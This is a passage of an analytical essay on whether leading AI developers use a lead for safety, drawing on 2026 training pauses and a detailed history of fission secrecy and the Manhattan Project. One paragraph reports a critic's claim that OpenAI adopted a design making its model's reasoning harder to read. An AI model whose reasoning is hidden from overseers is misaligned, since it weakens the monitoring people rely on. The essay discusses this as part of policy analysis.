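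Amodei defends staying in front by arguing that a leader can pull the industry towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible policy, job candidates and customers start asking other companies for the same. OpenAI's quick promise of embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) takes up both concessions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and sees less reason for a company to push the frontier forward if it can set a good example from second place.

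Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". With rivals two or three months behind, a company that believes this would not stop for six months, however seriously it took the danger.

Companies also decide for themselves when they have been careful enough. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that on 23 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had judged its protections sufficient, while admitting that future models might find other gaps. Some employees at both companies fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, according to Business Today. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

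A developer that loses the lead may take more risks. Obsolete, a newsletter that campaigns against the AI race, argues that OpenAI took its greatest risks, including the design that makes Astra's reasoning harder to read, after it fell behind Anthropic. This would fit *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which developers that are behind gamble because they expect to lose. But it is one critic's reading of OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI was not far behind.

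### How much a short lead can reveal

In the developers' defence, hardly any of them have had a lead long enough to show whether they would use it for caution. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months at most, and the gap with China at six to 12 months. If no company ever gets a nine-month lead, it is hard to tell which ones would spend six months of it on safety.

The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's year in the lead with GPT-4. In Amodei's view, however, safety researchers couldn't have learned much from the models of that time, so even a careful developer might have seen little use in stopping.

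A short delay is weak evidence that a leading developer is cautious, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks the leader is equally likely to be cautious or mainly commercial. In a close race, a cautious company might announce a six-week delay 60 per cent of the time, and a commercial one 40 per cent of the time, because the delay does little harm and attracts praise. Seeing the delay then raises the probability that the company is cautious from 50 to only 60 per cent. Now suppose the company is nine months ahead and pauses for six months. If a cautious company would do that 60 per cent of the time and a commercial one only 5 per cent, the probability rises to 92 per cent.

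The 2026 cases are also few and not independent. They come from two companies, several followed the same attack, and the companies themselves supplied most of the dates and reasons. They are good enough evidence that frontier developers will stop for days or weeks without a long lead, and that one of them will withhold a valuable product for months over a specific danger. They aren't enough to estimate how much of a longer lead a company would use for safety. As the theory predicts, Anthropic waited longest over Mythos, when it claimed its clearest lead. But that wait delayed a release, and the company's only planned delay to development is about six weeks long.

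An embedded evaluator could provide better evidence, even without a longer lead, by recording a company's training schedule before any delay, checking which projects stopped, and reporting what the staff did instead. That would remove most of the doubt about Anthropic's six weeks. It still wouldn't show what a developer does once it knows that its rivals are far behind. The best-known precedent for that situation is the Manhattan Project, which continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

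## The fission secrecy debate of 1939 to 1945

In 1939, before any government had decided to build an atomic bomb, a few physicists argued about publication and tried to keep fission research out of the journals. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of that research.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that neutrons can split uranium. Physicists soon saw that this process, fission, would release enormous energy if it could sustain itself in a chain reaction. A uranium nucleus that splits releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average, but some escape and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Physicists write k for the average number that split another nucleus. Over 100 rounds of fission, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 600 if k is 0.995 but grow to about 1,650 if k is 1.005. Whether a chain reaction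 was possible therefore depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and nobody had measured this when the news reached the United States in January 1939.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked the secrecy, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction couldn't work, which was true of the version he had at the time.

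Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi saw only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

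On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. He said physicists might have to hold back their results, and he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

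The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi opposed the delay but went along with the majority.

Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, so Szilard and his friends kept trying. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to protect their claim to a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication could do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although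 he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

### Why the Paris team refused

Joliot-Curie replied that the plan was reasonable but came too late, and he soon decided to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team also had practical reasons to publish. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that everyone would follow it. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

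A misleading news story made matters worse by implying that the Washington group had already announced the discovery of the neutrons. That group had actually seen a different kind, which appears seconds after fission and is too rare to sustain a chain reaction.

George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, then had to decide whether Columbia would withhold its own papers. Szilard recalled that Rabi, after meeting a physicist in Illinois who knew the results, had concluded that they were no longer secret. Szilard had told this physicist about them in confidence. Pegram decided to publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

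Weart thinks the secrecy plan came "within an inch of success". That may be generous, because the plan needed every group to cooperate. If seven groups had each independently been 90 per cent likely to join and keep their word, the chance of all seven doing so would have been only 48 per cent.

### What the 1939 papers set off

The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper led to official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, makes the stronger claim that the publication caused several powers to begin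 nuclear weapons programmes.

Weart's account fits the dates better, because the programmes begun in 1939 were for research. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Britain decided to build a bomb in the late summer of 1941. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942 to find out whether a bomb was possible.

The Paris physicists would also have gained only limited time by staying silent. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* reports that the Soviet physicists Flerov and Rusinov measured the neutrons themselves. German physicists could have done so too, but the experiment took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, and Weart found only two groups working on it in early 1939. Publication may therefore have brought German research forward by some months. It also brought British research forward, and in 1941 a British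 report helped persuade the United States that a bomb was feasible.

### How American physicists came to censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard used the threat of publication to get the US government's attention. He wrote a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold it. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs the previous August, then told the White House that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it. This led to another meeting of the government's uranium committee, where an admiral suggested that the physicists could censor themselves.

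That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing the paper.

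The physicists didn't catch everything. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step in making plutonium, by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any help from the government. The discoverers of plutonium later wrote two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details didn't appear until after the war, according to a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (Inference, 2021).

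Breit succeeded partly because he had a position at the National Academy of Sciences, and partly because he promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. France was also collapsing as he wrote, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### Whether the withheld graphite figure misled Germany

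Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. It must absorb very few neutrons itself. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a high absorption in graphite. Germany abandoned graphite for heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thought that if Fermi and Anderson had published their much lower figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

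Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) checked this story against wartime reports and modern simulations in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. The table gives their figures in millibarns, a measure of how readily an atom absorbs a neutron.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
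| American graphite from a purer raw material (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| American graphite with further purification (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, German estimate of 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, American estimate of 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Bothe's graphite was worse than the American kinds, mainly because it contained boron. One boron atom per million carbon atoms raises absorption by about a fifth, and his graphite had about seven per million. He mistakenly attributed most of the absorption to the carbon itself, which the American estimate would have contradicted. That estimate was nearly right only by luck, since Fermi's experiment also had errors and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

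But Germany discovered the problem without the American figure, when Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged that Bothe's sample was impure, but still ruled out graphite because it thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make.

Park and colleagues think Germany was right to give up on graphite. The American success depended on unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German industry lost its imports of American coke in January 1940, about three months before Fermi and Anderson had a figure to publish, and badly needed its remaining coke for steel. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. He was probably thinking of a heating process that removes other impurities but not boron.

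So secrecy about this figure probably hindered Germany very little. It may even have held back Britain, where physicists also regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator. Germany's own secrecy also did some damage. The Army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about the boron that Hanle had found in his graphite.

### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

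In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum adds that he also gave a seminar urging a return to uranium research and wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project.

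Flerov was right about the silence, but Soviet leaders had received earlier warnings. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) called for a military nuclear programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, but leading Moscow scientists opposed the idea. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London passed on the British report, which explained that a bomb was feasible and roughly how long it would take to build. Nobody acted on the report because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and German troops were approaching Moscow.

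Holloway links Stalin's September 1942 order to intelligence about German work. The archive's summary of a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Beria credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov's letter may have helped, but the Soviet Union would probably have started a project without it.

Soviet physicists also worked out for themselves how much uranium a bomb would need, one of the most important numbers. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, when others had assumed tons. They kept this result secret, but Peierls had already published a paper on how to do such calculations, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used that paper in 1941 to estimate that 10 kilograms would be enough.

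Even with this estimate, the Soviet Union moved slowly. Its spies had collected an extraordinary amount of detail, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998), yet in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people for the main laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way. Proof that a bomb worked sped up the Soviet project more than four years of information about how to build one.

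### Fear of a German bomb

American leaders feared Germany most in the middle of 1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German progress. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. His warning also supported his case for more money and faster work.

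By then the German Army had handed its project to a civilian ministry because it didn't expect useful results soon enough. Holloway cites an estimate that the project employed about 1,000 people in total. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked what the physicists needed, Werner Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided they weren't serious.

This kind of hidden weakness can make a race more dangerous than it need be. But if each side had seen the other's work in 1942, the Americans would have had less reason to hurry, while the Germans might have had more, because German officials had given up partly in the belief that nobody else was likely to succeed during the war. The formal models of races leave out this effect, because every competitor in them already knows the technology can work.

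It is unclear whether secrecy kept the Germans from learning about the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly anything published on the question. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb doesn't settle it, since German officials might have received reports and not believed them.

Allied intelligence on Germany improved slowly. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final. If he had started with a 30 per cent chance that Germany had a serious project, and thought that British spies would miss such a project one time in five, finding nothing would have lowered the chance to about 8 per cent. That might still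 be far too high for someone who thought a German bomb would decide the war.

American scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves wasn't fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

### The project after the German threat faded

The Manhattan Project didn't slow down after this news. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason to be there. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The laboratory tested the first bomb about ten weeks after the surrender, and the United States dropped two on Japan three weeks later.

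Einstein's regret about the bomb gives some idea of how much fear of Germany had mattered. He said in 1947, in a remark quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that if he had known that Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Doing nothing may not have made much difference, because Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter doesn't appear to have caused the project's later acceleration. By 1945, the project had factories, a large staff and a new target, and it no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

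The project took at least one extreme danger seriously. Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The physicists calculated that this was very unlikely to happen, though some remained uneasy until after the first test. They began checking while they still feared Germany, so the episode doesn't show what they would have done with a safe lead.

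The case is a discouraging but imperfect test of whether developers who are ahead in a race use their lead to be more cautious. The war with Japan was killing people every month, so delay risked lives in a way that an AI developer's delay wouldn't. Most of the danger also came from deliberate use of the bomb, and six more months of laboratory work would have done little to reduce it.

Scientists at Chicago had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about the consequences of the bomb. According to CERN Courier, the pace at Chicago eased because the laboratory had largely solved its main problems, and its scientists then began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war. Szilard and James Franck were prominent among those who favoured international control.

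### Bohr's proposals and the Smyth Report

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and then advised the project. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, without explaining how to build it. He thought the Soviet Union would learn of the bomb anyway, and would be more willing to accept international control if its allies had told it early. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea that September and agreed to make enquiries about Bohr to make sure he didn't leak anything to the Russians.

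Bohr wanted openness about capabilities but not about methods. His proposal would have revealed almost nothing new to Stalin, because Soviet spies had already supplied far more than Bohr proposed to share. Stalin would have learned mainly that his allies were willing to tell him. We can't know whether that would have built enough trust for an agreement, and it might instead have led Stalin to start his crash programme a year earlier.

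The American government published far more once it had used the bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics, the use of graphite reactors to make plutonium, and the ways of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. It left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb to squeeze its plutonium core. It also omitted the exact amounts of material in a bomb and most of the engineering another country would have needed to copy the factories.

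The report was meant to let citizens discuss a weapon that their government had built in secret, and to show the project's scientists what they could now talk about. The most useful information for a country starting its own project was probably which approaches had worked, since that country could then avoid spending years on those that hadn't.

Readers could also work out some of what Smyth had omitted. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how they started from the Smyth Report, "extrapolated into dangerous territory", and then tried, against the War Department's wishes, to publish what they had learned. Many former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was no secret to keep, because Soviet physicists were just as able to discover the truth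 about nature.

That argument was right about the physics, and Zeldovich and Khariton's work is good evidence for it. It was less convincing about engineering, because much of what Soviet spies collected was not the kind of information that physics journals published.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who also looked to the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, warns against expecting them to follow the same course. Chance played a large part in the bomb's development, and the same process might turn out differently a second time.

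Szilard had to persuade professors to hold back papers, though they earned money and reputation by publishing. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who did so. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, and can forbid their staff to publish. But they have no equivalent of Breit's committee. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, whereas an AI developer can post its findings online whenever it likes. One capable developer could undo the others' secrecy by publishing, much as the Paris team did.

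Most of the physicists who had refused to withhold fission results in April 1939 were willing to do so in June 1940, and the German advance had changed their minds more than their experiments had. AI developers who wanted a similar agreement in peacetime would be closer to the position of Szilard in 1939, when he sought secrecy before the war had begun.

The graphite case is a good analogy for AI, because AI developers also need more than knowledge. A German physicist with Fermi's figure would still have lacked pure coke, just as an AI developer who knows a leading developer's methods may lack chips. Such shortages eventually end. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the next year the Soviet Union found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied.

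Frisch and Peierls's calculation was more dangerous to publish than the graphite figure, because it cut the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb from tons to kilograms. The closest equivalents in AI are methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a powerful model. If a developer can keep only a few methods secret, these seem the best choices.

AI is much easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from its spies and still took until 1949 to test its first bomb, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Anyone with enough chips who steals a model's weights can run the model almost immediately. Withholding papers therefore protects an AI developer much less than it protected the Manhattan Project, unless the developer also secures its weights.

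The bombing of Hiroshima is evidence that news about capabilities can be harmful. It gave the Soviet Union no blueprint for a bomb, but it showed Stalin what he would lack without one. AI developers already believe that much stronger systems are possible, so a new test result should surprise them less. Governments that haven't yet joined the race might react more like Stalin if they saw AI win a battle or disable a country's defences.

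Groves couldn't send inspectors to German laboratories, so he had to wait for the army to capture them. In peacetime, competing AI companies can let the same outside evaluator examine both sides during the race, and could learn within weeks that a feared rival is far behind. Judging by the Manhattan Project, they would also need to decide beforehand how they will respond if a rival turns out to be behind.
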